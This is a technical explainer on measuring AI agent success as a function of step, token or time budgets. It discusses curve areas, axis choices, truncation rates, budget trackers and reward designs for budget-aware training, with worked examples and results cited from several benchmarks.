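A plain average over a doubling grid approximates the area on a logarithmic axis, where every doubling of the budget has the same width. There, each solved task contributes log(endpoint/cost) / log(endpoint/lower limit), so a task solved in 10 steps on a range from 1 to 200 contributes log 20 / log 200, or 0.57. Averaging over all ten tasks gives A an area of 0.35 and B an area of 0.30, whereas B led by 0.69 to 0.57 on a linear axis with the same endpoint.

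Each axis implies a different distribution of user budgets. On the linear axis, a budget between 100 and 200 steps is as likely as one between 0 and 100, and the median user has 100 steps. On the logarithmic axis, a budget between 100 and 200 steps is as likely as one between 5 and 10, and the median user has about 14 steps. At 14 steps A has solved four tasks and B none, which helps explain why A wins on the logarithmic axis. B overtakes A on that axis only when the endpoint reaches 700 steps, compared with 80 on the linear one.

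A logarithmic axis makes sense when budgets vary by orders of magnitude. A hobbyist might spend 50,000 tokens on a task and a large company 50 million. A linear axis up to 50 million would give all budgets below 50,000 a thousandth of the total weight. If every user allows between 40 and 60 steps, the two axes give nearly the same weights, so the choice hardly matters.

Graham and colleagues recommend a uniform distribution over steps to someone who knows only the range of the budget. That distribution is not uniform in the logarithm of steps, and someone who doesn't even know the budget's order of magnitude has reason to spread the weight evenly over the logarithm instead. An evaluator who doesn't know the budget therefore still has to make some assumption about who will use the agent.

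A logarithmic axis can't start at zero, and a low starting point can give much of the width to budgets too small for any agent to succeed. On the axis from 1 to 200 steps, the stretch below 5 steps, where neither agent has solved anything, is 30% of the width. The share is larger on an axis from 1 token to 10 million if no run succeeds with fewer than 10,000 tokens. Success is then zero over more than half the width, so no agent can have an area above 0.43.

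The area metric of the AutoDL challenge deals with this by adding a constant before taking the logarithm. ChaLearn, which organises machine-learning competitions, ran this one with partners in 2019 and 2020. Each contestant submitted a program that had to train a classifier on an unfamiliar dataset within 20 minutes. The program could make predictions as often as it liked, and the latest ones counted until it made new ones. Liu, Pavao and colleagues (2022), in *Winning solutions and post-challenge analyses of the ChaLearn AutoDL challenge 2019*, give the score as

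area = 1/log(1 + T/t₀) × ∫₀ᵀ s(t)/(t + t₀) dt

Here s(t) is the quality of the latest predictions at time t, T is the 1,200-second time limit, and t₀ is a constant that the organisers set to 60 seconds. The weight 1/(t + t₀) is 21 times as large at the start as at the end. The first minute gets 23% of the total weight and the last ten minutes get 21%.

The organisers chose this axis to reward programs that produce something useful quickly, which helps people who need fast results or have little computing power. The organisers did not base the choice on data about how long users wait. The speech-classification contest in *AutoSpeech 2020* (2020) used the same weighting.

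As the constant t₀ shrinks towards zero, the score depends only on the very start of the curve, and as t₀ grows, the score approaches the ordinary linear average. With an endpoint of 200 steps, A leads B when t₀ is below about 14 steps, and B leads above that. At t₀ = 10, which keeps the challenge's ratio of endpoint to t₀, A leads only narrowly, by 0.468 to 0.456.

Liu and colleagues tested how much the choice of t₀ affected the results of their contest. On one dataset, a team called frozenmad had a larger area than a team called Kon for most values of t₀ but a smaller one when t₀ was large, because their curves crossed. The final ranking, which averaged each team's rank over ten datasets, barely changed with t₀, especially at the top, evidently because the best teams were good both early and late. In a comparison like the one between A and B, where one agent is fast and the other thorough,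 the choice of t₀ can still change which agent ranks higher.

They also tested the endpoint by rerunning 12 methods on six image and video tasks with two hours instead of 20 minutes. Only 13 of the 72 final scores changed by more than 0.05. Most curves had therefore levelled off within 20 minutes, and a longer time limit would mainly have extended their flat part. *Towards Automated Deep Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes the earlier contests in the series. Some curves crossed in those contests too, and programs that scored well on the area under the curve usually, but not always, had good final scores.

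### Where the range should start

Budgets at which no agent can succeed add only zeros to the curves. On a linear axis, including them shrinks every area by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. Starting at step 5 instead of step 0 raises A's area up to 50 steps from 0.48 to 0.53 and B's from 0.36 to 0.40, but A's area is still a third larger than B's. Including the zeros also shrinks the differences between agents' areas, so areas from two benchmarks aren't comparable if one of them includes a long range of budgets where no agent can succeed.

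Raising the lower limit further does change the ranking, because it excludes budgets at which the fast agent was winning. With an endpoint of 50, the areas are equal at 0.60 if the range starts at step 20, but B leads by 0.68 to 0.60 if it starts at step 25. The sensible lower limit is therefore near the length of the shortest possible solution, just before success becomes possible.

When nobody knows the shortest solution, the budget range can start at a measured point instead. The AISI study *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* records each model's onset, the first budget at which success exceeds 5%. A's onset is at 5 steps and B's is at 20. The study uses onset only to describe curves, and anyone who uses it to set the range for an area should apply the earliest onset to all agents. Starting each agent's range at its own onset would give A 0.53 and B 0.60, which rewards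 B for needing more steps before it starts to succeed. Even the earliest onset depends on which agents are compared, since a new agent might solve its first task in three steps and could lower it, whereas the length of a reference solution doesn't depend on the agents.

### Budgets relative to each task

A single cap cuts off the longest tasks first. To avoid that, the evaluator can set each task's budget relative to its shortest solution.

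*EmbodiedCLBench* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) bases the step budget for simulated household chores on the shortest path to the goal. At each step, the agent chooses one of several offered actions, such as walking to a cup or picking it up. The researchers mapped the states an agent can reach in each task and found the shortest path with breadth-first search, which tries all shorter routes before any longer one. This path has six steps in the basic tasks and 12 in the standard advanced ones. In the main tests, an agent may use three steps more than the shortest path.

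They then varied the allowance from zero to six extra steps, using one model and harness on the advanced tasks. With no extra steps, the agent succeeded on 0% of tasks if it had no practice on simpler ones, 7% if it had a written summary of such practice, and 15% if it had the full record. In the main results, which allowed three extra steps, the rates for the same model and harness were 8%, 33% and 44%. The order was the same at every allowance, so any reasonable weighting of the budgets would rank the three conditions the same way. But a reader who saw only the results with no extra steps would badly underestimate how much practice helps.

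A fixed number of extra steps is still a tighter allowance on longer tasks. In another test, the shortest paths ranged from nine to 18 steps, so three extra steps added a third to the shortest path on the easiest tasks but only a sixth on the hardest. The agent with the full record succeeded on 72% of tasks when the shortest path was nine steps and 42% when it was 12. Huang and colleagues attribute the fall to complexity, but some of it may come from the tighter allowance, since the agent has more chances to make a mistake on a longer task and still only three extra steps.

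Expressing the budget as a multiple of the task's shortest path avoids this. The range then starts naturally at 1, where only a perfect run succeeds, and an endpoint of 3 would let the agent take up to three times as long as necessary.

A cap based on a reference length is unreliable when the shortest solution is unknown. Breadth-first search finds the true minimum in a small simulated world, but nobody can search all the ways to repair a large program. An evaluator would have to use a human's or another agent's solution, which may be far from the shortest. Suppose the cap is one and a half times the reference length and the shortest possible solution takes eight steps, so the correct cap is 12. If the reference solution takes 20 steps, the cap becomes 30 and a very wasteful agent can pass. If the reference author combined several actions into one command that the agent's tools can't run,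 the reference may have only six steps. The cap is then nine, and an agent that takes ten steps fails despite using only two more than the minimum. These errors differ from task to task, so rescaling the budget axis can't remove the distortion they cause in the curve. For tasks without a trustworthy minimum, a common cap with a wide range is probably safer.

### Where the range should end

It's best to set the endpoint at the largest budget the agent's users will allow. A company that never lets an agent take more than 40 steps should end the range at 40, where A leads by 0.45 to 0.25, even though B would win at 200. The AISI study likewise asks evaluators to justify their test conditions by the purpose of the evaluation, the setting where people will use the model, or the kind of user they have in mind. If an evaluation tests whether a model could help with a cyberattack, the high end of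 the curve shows what a well-funded attacker could achieve, and the low end shows what someone with few resources could. A single endpoint can't represent both attackers well, so it makes sense to report an area for each.

For a comparison of models from different years, the study recommends a large range shared by all of them. Its authors also propose a simple check for whether a curve has levelled off by the end of the range. With success y in percentage points, growth at the cap is

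growth = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

Growth is the gain in success rate from the last doubling of the budget, divided by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.30) to convert it into the gain per tenfold increase. If success rises from 60% at half the budget cap to 63% at the cap, growth is about 10 points per tenfold increase. The study calls growth below 1 point weak, and by this test some of its curves were still rising at caps of 10 million tokens or more.

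The threshold allows a gain of only 0.3 percentage points over the last doubling of the budget. On 100 tasks attempted once each, a single success in that second half adds 1 percentage point, or 3.3 points per tenfold increase in budget, so the curve passes only if the second half brings no new successes. With 1,000 runs, the curve passes with three late successes but fails with four. A small benchmark therefore can't distinguish weak growth from moderate growth.

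The formula also uses only two points on the curve. At a cap of 50 steps, B's success is 80%, and at 25 steps it is 40%, so the formula gives a growth of 133 points per tenfold increase in steps, although B's curve has been flat since step 35. The formula doesn't give zero until the cap reaches 70 steps. It can also miss later growth: at a cap of 18 steps it gives zero because B hasn't solved anything yet, although all eight of B's successes come later. It helps to look at the whole curve before accepting either result.

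A curve plotted against tokens may also flatten because a time limit or a cap on steps stops the runs. The flat stretch then begins where that other limit takes effect, and a larger token budget appears useless. The AISI researchers warn about this in discussing evaluations with turn caps and timeouts.

The evaluator should fix the endpoint before seeing the results. Anyone who has seen the curves of A and B can make A win by stopping at 60 steps or B win by stopping at 120, and can justify either choice. Graham and colleagues argue more generally that people should first decide what they value and then derive the score from that, while the SAT Competition has tended to choose a score and then look at the rankings it produces. An endpoint that depends on the agents being compared, such as the step at which the slowest one levels off, is also a problem, because adding another agent can change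 the areas of all the others.

Evaluators can fix the main analysis in advance and still try others afterwards. For A and B, the most useful extra fact is that the ranking on a linear axis changes at 80 steps. Readers can then compare 80 steps with their own budget instead of trusting the evaluator's choice.

### When the curve is still rising

The area under the curve correctly describes budgets up to the endpoint, even if the curve is still rising there, and a company that will never go beyond that range needs nothing more. Retention is less reliable in this case because it divides by success at the endpoint. Suppose an agent solves 40% of tasks at the small budget and 60% at the endpoint, but would have reached 80% with more steps. It appears to keep two thirds of its ability at the small budget when it really keeps half.

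If users might allow a larger budget than the endpoint, the remedy is to run every agent for longer, including those that have stopped improving. An evaluator can set a rule for this beforehand, such as doubling the cap until every agent's success rate is growing only weakly or the money runs out. All the areas must then be computed up to the same final cap.

When longer runs are too expensive, an evaluator can still calculate bounds on how much the missing part could matter. Suppose the evaluator stopped at 50 steps and wants to know who would lead at 100, without assuming that the curves stay flat. If a solved task stays solved, A's success between 50 and 100 steps is at least 0.6 and at most 1, so its area up to 100 steps is between 0.54 and 0.74. B's is between 0.58 and 0.68. Either agent could win, so A's lead at 50 steps is weak evidence of who would lead at 100. Fitting a smooth curve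 and extending it would produce a single winner, but only by assuming how the agents behave at untested budgets. It is better to publish the area with its endpoint, state the growth there, and leave the ranking at larger budgets open.

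## Experiments that run the agent separately under each limit

The most direct way to measure a success-versus-budget curve is a separate-run sweep. The evaluator runs the agent afresh under each cap and keeps everything else the same, including the model, tools and tasks. If the agent solves 40% of the tasks with a cap of 10 steps and 60% with a cap of 30, the tighter cap lowered its success rate by 20 percentage points, apart from random variation between runs.

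This difference includes anything the agent or the harness does differently because of the cap. For example, an agent that knows its limit may skip checks, and some harnesses prompt for a final answer when the budget runs out. If the harness just ends the run at the cap without warning, the agent can't react to the cap, so its first 10 steps under a cap of 50 are a fair sample of what it would do under a cap of 10. The evaluator could then get the same curve with fewer runs by scoring long recorded runs at several cut-offs.

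Agent A from the earlier examples solves six of its ten tasks by step 15 and reaches the cap on the other four. Running all ten tasks separately under caps of 10, 30 and 50 steps takes 90, 180 and 260 steps, respectively. The total is 530 steps, about twice as many as running them only under the cap of 50.

Running the agent separately at each cap also adds noise. If its true success rate is 60% at two caps and each is measured with 100 independent runs, the difference between the measured rates has a standard error of about 7 points, so a flat curve will often seem to rise or fall by that much. Using the same tasks at both caps reduces the noise if some tasks are reliably easy and others reliably hard, but it helps less when agents are inconsistent on the same task, as they often are. Wiedmann and colleagues ran each configuration of their scientific agents five times, and in 42% of configurations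 the agent finished within the time limit in some runs but not in others. They conclude that a reliable comparison takes about five runs per configuration, which would mean 15 runs per task for a sweep over three caps.

### Levelling off as fewer runs reach the cap

In *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs*, Dragic, Rio and Ifrah (2026) tested GRA, an agent that answers questions about a fictional bicycle factory by searching a knowledge graph, here a network of linked concepts and data tables. They limited it to 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 tool calls per question, on sets of 148 and 258 questions. On both sets, accuracy rose sharply up to 30 calls and then levelled off.

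They also counted the questions on which GRA used up its calls before it had chosen to answer:

| Budget | Out of calls, smaller set | Out of calls, larger set |
|---|---|---|
| 10 calls | 62 of 148 (42%) | 118 of 258 (46%) |
| 30 calls | 3 of 148 (2%) | 11 of 258 (4%) |

The truncation rate is the share of runs that reach the cap before the agent finishes, and it helps explain why the curve flattens. If the agent acts the same way under both caps, raising the cap can only change the truncated runs. With a cap of 30 calls, 4% of runs in the larger set are truncated, so more calls could add at most about 4 percentage points to the success rate. The assumption holds only roughly for GRA, because it receives the budget from its harness, along with a warning when about 80% is gone.

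A truncated run can still succeed, because GRA has to answer with whatever it has found when its calls run out. With a limit of 10 calls, it got 63.6% of the larger set right and 94 questions wrong. It ran out of calls on 118 questions, so it must have answered at least 24 of those correctly. If the harness had stopped these runs without requiring an answer, accuracy could not have exceeded 54%.

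An agent's average use does not reliably predict where the curve will flatten, because a cap near the average cuts off many of the longer runs. GRA averaged about 13 turns on the larger set once truncation was rare, but Dragic and colleagues found that budgets below 20 calls often ended the search too early.

*EpiBench* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for agents that answer chains of questions about scientific papers. The agent has to find the papers, read their figures and tables, and get every question in the chain right. The researchers allowed 5, 10 or 15 tool calls per question. Between 5 and 10 calls, success rose for the models they tested and the rate of failures at the cap dropped sharply. Between 10 and 15, success hardly changed and the failure rate at the cap fell only slightly. As with GRA, an agent that reaches the cap gets one more chance to answer.

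The plateau in EpiBench partly reflects the benchmark's rules. To test memory, the harness switches off all tools for the last question, so the agent must rely on what it found earlier. Extra calls can help with that question only if they improve the evidence the agent collects beforehand. When Dong and colleagues allowed tools on the last question, success rose substantially. The agents could therefore make good use of more calls on that question, but the larger cap added calls only to the earlier ones.

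The kind of task also affects where the curve flattens. *InterLV-Search* (Hou, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on questions that require them to alternate between searching for text and images. Some questions use a fixed offline collection of about 15,000 items, and others use the open web. Offline, accuracy levelled off at around five to seven steps. On the web, the first five steps brought a large improvement for every model, and larger budgets often helped further. The paper attributes this difference to the offline evidence paths being fixed, while on the web an agent needs spare steps to try other pages and recover from poor evidence. The offline tests also used smaller budgets than the web tests, so the offline plateau covers a shorter range of budgets.

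These curves start well above zero because a model can answer some of the questions from memory. GPT-5.4 got 27% of the offline questions right without any tools and 38% with the standard budget of seven steps. On the web, it got 20% right without tools and 44% with ten steps. Without tools, it therefore retains 72% of its offline success but only 45% of its web success. High retention at a very small budget can mean that the agent gains little from interacting.

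In the EmbodiedCLBench household tasks, agents that have practised on simpler tasks lose less of their success under a tight step limit. When the limit drops from three steps above the shortest path to the shortest path itself, the agent with the full record of its practice completes 15% of the tasks instead of 44%, so it keeps 34% of its success. The agent with a written summary of its practice keeps 21%, and the agent without practice keeps none. This is probably because practised agents waste fewer steps. Huang and colleagues found that they chose impossible actions 13% to 20% less often.

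The 44% would have been hard to predict from the 15% with a simple model of errors, so success has to be measured at several budgets. With no extra steps, the agent must choose correctly at all 12 steps of the shortest path. If its probability of choosing correctly were the same at every step, a 15% success rate would imply a probability of about 85% per step. If each wrong choice then used up only one step, three extra steps would raise success to about 83%, almost twice the measured 44%. Some wrong choices probably take several steps to undo, and the agent may repeat its mistakes or find some tasks much harder than others.

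### Dips and sampling noise

Some published curves dip as the budget grows. Huang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, tested a planning agent in a simulated kitchen. They limited how many thinking tokens the model could write before each action, which is a limit per step and not for the whole run. They used 100 tasks at each of nine budgets:

| Thinking tokens per step | Tasks solved out of 100 |
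|---|---|
| 30 | 0 |
| 100 | 2 |
| 200 | 6 |
| 300 | 8 |
| 450 | 5 |
| 600 | 10 |
| 900 | 8 |
| 1,200 | 8 |
| 2,400 | 14 |

Success drops by three tasks at 450 tokens and by two at 900. If the runs are independent, the standard errors of these differences are 3.5 and 4.0 tasks, so both drops are smaller than one standard error. Comparing results task by task could be more precise, because the agent attempted the same tasks at each budget. But even if the agent lost three tasks at 450 tokens and gained none, three changes that were each equally likely to be a gain or a loss would all go in the same direction one time in four. Two such changes would do so half the time. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the dips may be random, and neither is good evidence of a real decline. The rise from 2 tasks at 100 tokens to 14 at 2,400 is over three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

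There may be a larger fall beyond the end of the table. With no limit on its thinking, the agent solved only 6 tasks, which the researchers attribute to overthinking. That is 1.9 standard errors below the 14 tasks it solved with a limit of 2,400 tokens. But 14 is the best of nine results, which exaggerates the gap, and the agent with a limit also gets advice in its prompt on using its thinking tokens. These results therefore don't establish that overthinking caused the fall, though it is a plausible explanation.

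*Learning from Trials and Errors* (Hong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller dip. In its experiment, a robot arm has to fit objects into the compartments of a cupboard, and the model that directs it retrains itself during the run on its own critiques. The score was 51.5% with a limit of 30 steps, 60.0% with 50 and 59.4% with 100. This score appears to be the share of objects the robot placed in a compartment, rather than the share of tasks it completed.

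The researchers suggest that agents with too many steps explore more instead of committing to a placement, and that their errors build up. Errors could build up in any long run, but a higher limit can only make an agent explore more if the agent knows the limit. The drop is also only 0.6 points, which may be due to chance. If the placements were independent, the robot would have to handle over 50,000 objects at each limit for a drop that small to reach two standard errors, which would fill more than 6,000 cupboards at eight objects each.

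Hong and colleagues also gave a simpler version of their agent, without the self-critique, three times as many steps on a set of household tasks. Its average success rate fell from 8.79% to 8.46%. The percentages for each type of task match one task lost out of 34 in one category and one gained out of 63 in another, so the agent solved the same number of tasks as before. The average fell only because it weights both categories equally, although one has almost twice as many tasks.

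A stronger candidate for a real decline comes from InterLV-Search. On the benchmark's first level, SenseNova-MARS-32B, a model designed for search, answered 188 of 975 questions correctly without tools but only 153 with tools and up to three steps. The drop is about two standard errors, but this is one of 24 such comparisons in the study. Adding tools also changes the prompt, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the budget. Still, extra searches could plausibly hurt because, as Hou and colleagues suggest, they can bring in distracting material that the model fails to filter out.

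### If the decline is real

Under a silent cap, a larger budget can lower success only if the agent undoes a success it already had. It might replace a correct answer with a wrong one, or knock over an object it had placed correctly. A tight cap can also help when the harness asks for an answer at the limit, because the agent has to answer before it can abandon a good idea.

If the success rate falls as the budget grows, the right area depends on whether the user can control when the agent stops. Suppose the cupboard score had dropped to 40% at 100 steps instead of 59.4%. By the trapezoid rule, the area from 30 to 100 steps would be 0.52, which is the right figure for someone who can't control when the agent stops. But someone with 100 steps available could stop the agent at 50 and get the 60% success rate. For that user, the evaluator should replace each point on the curve with the best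 score at any cap up to that budget, which gives an area of 0.59. With the real scores, both methods give 0.59.

Replacing dips in this way keeps every lucky result and discards the unlucky ones. In PACE, it would raise the results at 900 and 1,200 tokens from 8 tasks to 10, even though the 10 may have been luck. It is better to choose the best cap from one set of runs and measure success at that cap in another.

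Retention also becomes misleading. In the imagined cupboard case, the agent would keep 150% of its final success when the budget fell from 100 steps to 50. A figure above 100% is a sign that either success really falls as the budget grows or the measurements are noisy, and in both cases success at the largest budget is a poor reference.

### When more time lowers the score

Some of the best evidence that extra budget can hurt comes from Wiedmann and colleagues, who ran scientific agents with time limits of 5, 10 or 20 minutes. On three of the four main tasks, the agent had to find and use a specialist model that does the task better than a general language model. The score is 0 if the agent does no better than the language model alone and 1 if it matches the specialist.

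More time let more runs finish, but whether the score rose depended on the language model and the information in the prompt. As the time limit grew, the average score fell with the small and medium-sized language models and rose with the largest. Agents with instructions for loading and calling the specialist model scored higher with more time, whereas agents with less information didn't.

One task was to estimate the redshift of galaxies (how far their light has shifted towards longer wavelengths) from images. When the prompt contained no information about the specialist model, agents scored lower when they had more time. Wiedmann and colleagues suggest that an agent that doesn't know what to do may use the extra time to continue an unproductive approach before submitting something.

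But their average score covers only finished runs, so it can fall even if no run gets worse. For example, one configuration might have five runs, of which two finish within 5 minutes and score 0.9 each, and three need 20 minutes and score 0.5 each. When the time limit rises from 5 to 20 minutes, the average over finished runs falls from 0.9 to 0.66. If unfinished runs count as 0, the average rises from 0.36 to 0.66. On this scale, 0 is a reasonable score for an unfinished run, because the user could still use the language model's own answer.

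The researchers partly checked for this problem by comparing only configurations that completed under every time limit, and the patterns largely held. But the mix of runs within a configuration can still change if more of its five runs finish with more time. Computing an area under the curve requires a score for every run at every limit, including runs that don't finish.

The effect of time was also small compared with the noise. On the redshift task, averaged over all configurations, the score differed between time limits by only about 0.2 times the standard deviation of scores across repeated runs. A difference that small would reach two standard errors only with about 200 finished runs at each limit. The study had 720 runs at each limit, but most evaluations have far fewer. The result for one model also may not hold for another. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Claude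 Sonnet 5, the time limit affected the score more than any other setting they varied, including the information in the prompt.

### What three budgets can show

A sweep over three caps can show that an agent succeeds much less often under a tight limit, but not where between two caps its success rate rises. It is also weak evidence of a plateau. EpiBench has 102 chains of questions. Suppose a model succeeds on 40% of them at both 10 and 15 calls. If the runs are independent, the 95% interval for the true difference is about −13 to +13 percentage points. A large hidden gain is less likely when several models level off at the same cap, but one model's results at three caps can't rule it out.

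The truncation rate can set a tighter limit on how much a larger budget would help. In another test, with up to 45 turns, GRA answered 87.6% of the larger question set correctly using the same language model. Around that level, even if two budgets gave equal success rates on 258 questions, the true gain from the larger one could still be about 6 points. If GRA acts the same way with a larger budget, the truncation rate at 30 calls limits the gain to about 4 points on the larger set and 2 on the smaller one. An evaluator can calculate this limit without running the agent for longer.

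Evaluators should report the truncation rate next to every success rate in a sweep, along with how many of the truncated runs succeeded. If the success rate stays flat as the budget grows and few runs reach the cap, a larger budget can't help much. If it stays flat but many runs reach the cap, the agent is using the extra budget without solving more tasks, and only longer runs can show whether it would eventually solve more.

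The truncation rate can show which agent has the larger area up to a limit beyond the endpoint. The curves up to 50 steps don't determine whether agent A or agent B has the larger area up to 100. But suppose A gave up on its four failed tasks before step 50. Its truncation rate is then zero, so a larger cap would change nothing, and its area up to 100 steps is exactly 0.54. B's area is at least 0.58, which is larger, even though neither agent has run for more than 50 steps.

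## Experiments in which the agent knows its budget

An agent that knows its budget can pace itself, so telling it the budget can change its success-versus-budget curve. When agent B from the earlier examples isn't told about its caps of 10, 30 and 50 steps, it solves 0%, 60% and 80% of its tasks. Suppose that B, when told it has 10 steps, skips its usual checks and solves 30%, while its results at 30 and 50 steps stay the same. By the trapezoid rule, its area rises from 0.50 to 0.575, which is above agent A's 0.55 if A ignores the information. Knowing the budget can also lower success, because an agent that rushes may fail a task it would have solved in eight careful steps.

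Telling the agent its budget also changes what the area under the curve means. If the agent isn't told, the area is its expected success rate when it is stopped without warning at a random point in the range. If it is told, the area is its expected success rate when the user's budget is random but the agent learns it before starting. Stated budgets are usually closer to real use, because a company that sets a limit can easily put it in the prompt.

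### Success within the budget, and compliance

An evaluator can tell an agent its budget without enforcing it. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) let agents run past the stated budget. They measured within-budget success, which is the share of runs that succeed without exceeding the budget, and compliance, which is the share of runs that finish within the budget whether or not they succeed.

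For example, 100 runs with a stated budget of 10 steps might turn out like this:

| | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Finished within 10 steps | 40 | 15 |
| Went over 10 steps | 25 | 20 |

Within-budget success is 40%, compliance is 55%, and success regardless of budget is 65%. An enforced cap would cut off the 45 runs in the bottom row, so success would be 40%, or possibly higher if the harness gives unfinished runs credit for work completed by step 10.

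Compliance with a budget is easy to achieve on its own, since an agent that gives up at the first step always complies. Compliance matters most to users who don't want to enforce a cap, for example because stopping an agent in the middle of a bank transfer would be worse than letting it take two more steps.

### Showing search agents what they have left

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether web-search agents benefit from a larger budget. The agents could run searches and open pages, with the same limit on each. On BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require persistent browsing, raising the limit from 10 to 100 improved the accuracy of an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro only from 10.3% to 12.6%. The agent averaged about 14 searches per question whether the limit was 30, 50 or 100. At 50, fewer than 1% of runs used up their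 searches, so raising the limit further without telling the agent could have added less than one percentage point to its accuracy.

The researchers then added a tracker that, after every tool result, shows the agent how much of each budget it has used and how much remains. Accuracy was 12.8% with a limit of 10 and 14.6% with a limit of 100. The plateau at 12.6% therefore came at least partly from the agent stopping early on questions it could have answered. When few runs are truncated, raising the cap without telling the agent won't help, but an agent that knows about the extra budget may still use it.

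The gain at 100 is small compared with the noise, since each figure has a spread of 1.2 points over three repetitions. But with that limit the tracker came out ahead in all nine combinations of three models and three sets of questions, which would be unlikely if it had no effect. It made a larger difference in two other kinds of work:

| Task and limit on tool calls | Success without tracker | Success with tracker |
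|---|---|---|
| Customer service, 10 | 47.8% | 55.5% |
| Customer service, 30 | 59.0% | 61.4% |
| Customer service, 50 | 59.0% | 63.2% |
| Software repair, 50 | 36.8% | 55.4% |
| Software repair, 70 | 63.0% | 70.0% |

The tracker made the agents more successful and more robust to tighter limits. When the limit fell from 50 calls to 10 in customer service, the agent kept 88% of its success with the tracker and 81% without it. When the limit fell from 70 to 50 in software repair, the figures were 79% and 58%. The tracker may have prompted the repair agent to finish its repair before the calls ran out. It didn't help by making the agent work longer, since with a limit of 50 the agent averaged about 46 calls with or without it.

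Without the tracker, the customer-service results at 30 and 50 calls are identical, including the average cost, as one would expect if no run reached 30 calls. With the tracker, the agent sees a different number at each limit, so the evaluator needs separate runs even if the agent never comes close to either limit. The rise from 61.4% to 63.2% may be chance, because it is based on four attempts at each of 114 tasks.

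The tracker also includes advice. In the web-search version, the prompt includes instructions to send three to five queries at once while at least 70% of the budget remains, and a single focused query when between 10% and 30% remains. The experiments therefore measure the combined effect of the count and the advice. To separate them, an evaluator would need a third group of runs in which the agent sees only the count.

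### Training agents to work within a budget

Showing a small model its budget may not be enough to make it succeed within that budget. Lamb and colleagues ran versions of the language model Qwen3.5 with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters on AppWorld, where an agent carries out everyday requests by writing code that operates simulated apps. Both versions saw their total and remaining budget at every turn. With a budget of 36 steps, the larger model achieved a within-budget success of only 37%, and the smaller one 19%. When the budget was in tokens, the larger model stayed within it in fewer than half of its runs.

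The researchers then trained the models to work within a budget. On AppWorld, they trained separate agents for budgets measured in steps, tokens and calls to the apps. They trained others on BabyAI, a simple grid world described in text, with budgets measured in turns. Each agent practised with six budgets. For the larger model with step budgets on AppWorld, these were 10, 15, 18, 22, 25 and 29 steps. The researchers chose them to span the range that a model trained only to succeed would normally use.

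The training method was reinforcement learning. The agent attempted each task eight times with the same budget, and each run received a score called the reward. Training then made the actions in runs with above-average rewards more likely and those in below-average runs less likely, so what the agent learned depended on how the reward ranked the eight runs.

Lamb and colleagues compared ten rewards that depend on the budget. In the table, R is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, C is the amount used divided by the budget, and E is the excess, max(0, C − 1). The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The last column gives the score for a success that uses 15 steps on a budget of 10.

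| Reward | Formula | Score for 15 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Trunc | R, with the run stopped at the budget | cannot happen |
| Gate | R if C ≤ 1, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Gate-Neg | R if C ≤ 1, otherwise −1 | −1 |
| Linear-Cost | R − min(1, C/2) | 0.25 |
| Sigmoid | R − σ(2(C − 1)) | 0.27 |
| Exp-Mag | R × e^(−2E) | 0.37 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | R + 1 − 2σ(2E) | 0.54 |
| Linear-Mag | R − ½ min(1, E) | 0.75 |
| Rate | R if C ≤ 1, otherwise R − p | 0 to 1 |
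| Dual | R if C ≤ 1, otherwise R − p − ½ min(1, E) | 0.25 to 0.75 |

In the last two rewards, p is a penalty for overspending that the training adjusts separately for each budget. It rises when more than 5% of the runs at that budget overspend and falls when fewer do. Its maximum is 1 for Rate and 0.5 for Dual.

Models trained with the better rewards had higher within-budget success and compliance than the untrained models and models trained only to succeed. The success curves for these rewards often converged at large budgets, where the limit hardly matters.

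The larger model also combined more app calls when steps were scarce. After training with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate or Dual, it made about 1.9 calls per step with a budget of 10 steps and 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32. The model trained only to succeed made about one call per step at every budget, although its prompt contained the same advice to combine calls. Cutting off a recorded 32-step run at step 10 would therefore not show what an agent that adjusts to its budget does when it has only 10 steps.

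The improvement carried over to budgets the agents had never practised with. For the larger model, the researchers tested 13 step budgets from 4 to 36, some between the training budgets and some outside their range. Without retraining, the agents also did better than the comparison models on harder AppWorld tasks with unfamiliar apps, and on ASTRA, a different test of personal assistants. They seem to have learned to respond to the stated number rather than just memorising a habit for each of the six training budgets. ASTRA is a limited test, because the researchers adapted it to let agents act through the same kind of code as on AppWorld.

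### Why no reward was best at everything

The strictest reward, Gate-Neg, generally produced the highest compliance but somewhat reduced within-budget success. The formula suggests why. Suppose an agent close to its limit can either stop and score 0 or continue, in which case it will succeed in time with probability q or else overspend and fail. With Gate, continuing can never score less than stopping. With Gate-Neg, the expected score for continuing is q − (1 − q), so continuing is worthwhile only if q is above one half. With Sigmoid-Gate, a failure that goes 10% over the budget scores about −0.1, so continuing is worthwhile if q is above about 9%.

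Dual did much better than Rate, probably because it also penalises the size of an overrun. If all eight attempts overspend and fail, Rate gives them the same score and the agent learns nothing from them. Dual gives a higher score to an attempt that went over by two steps than to one that went over by eight.

Lamb and colleagues summarised within-budget success across budgets in three ways. The win share is the share of budgets at which a reward gave the best result, with ties counting for everyone. The near-best share counts budgets at which it came within two percentage points of the best. The mean gap, which the researchers call regret, is the average distance to the best result at each budget. They averaged all three over eight settings, which combine the two model sizes with the three kinds of AppWorld budget and the BabyAI budget. Five of the ten rewards show the pattern:

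| Reward | Win share | Near-best share | Mean gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid-Gate | 20.1% | 36.9% | 3.82 |
| Gate-Neg | 16.1% | 26.0% | 6.00 |
| Gate | 12.4% | 39.8% | 3.33 |
| Dual | 10.8% | 38.8% | 2.92 |
| Linear-Mag | 3.1% | 6.5% | 14.01 |

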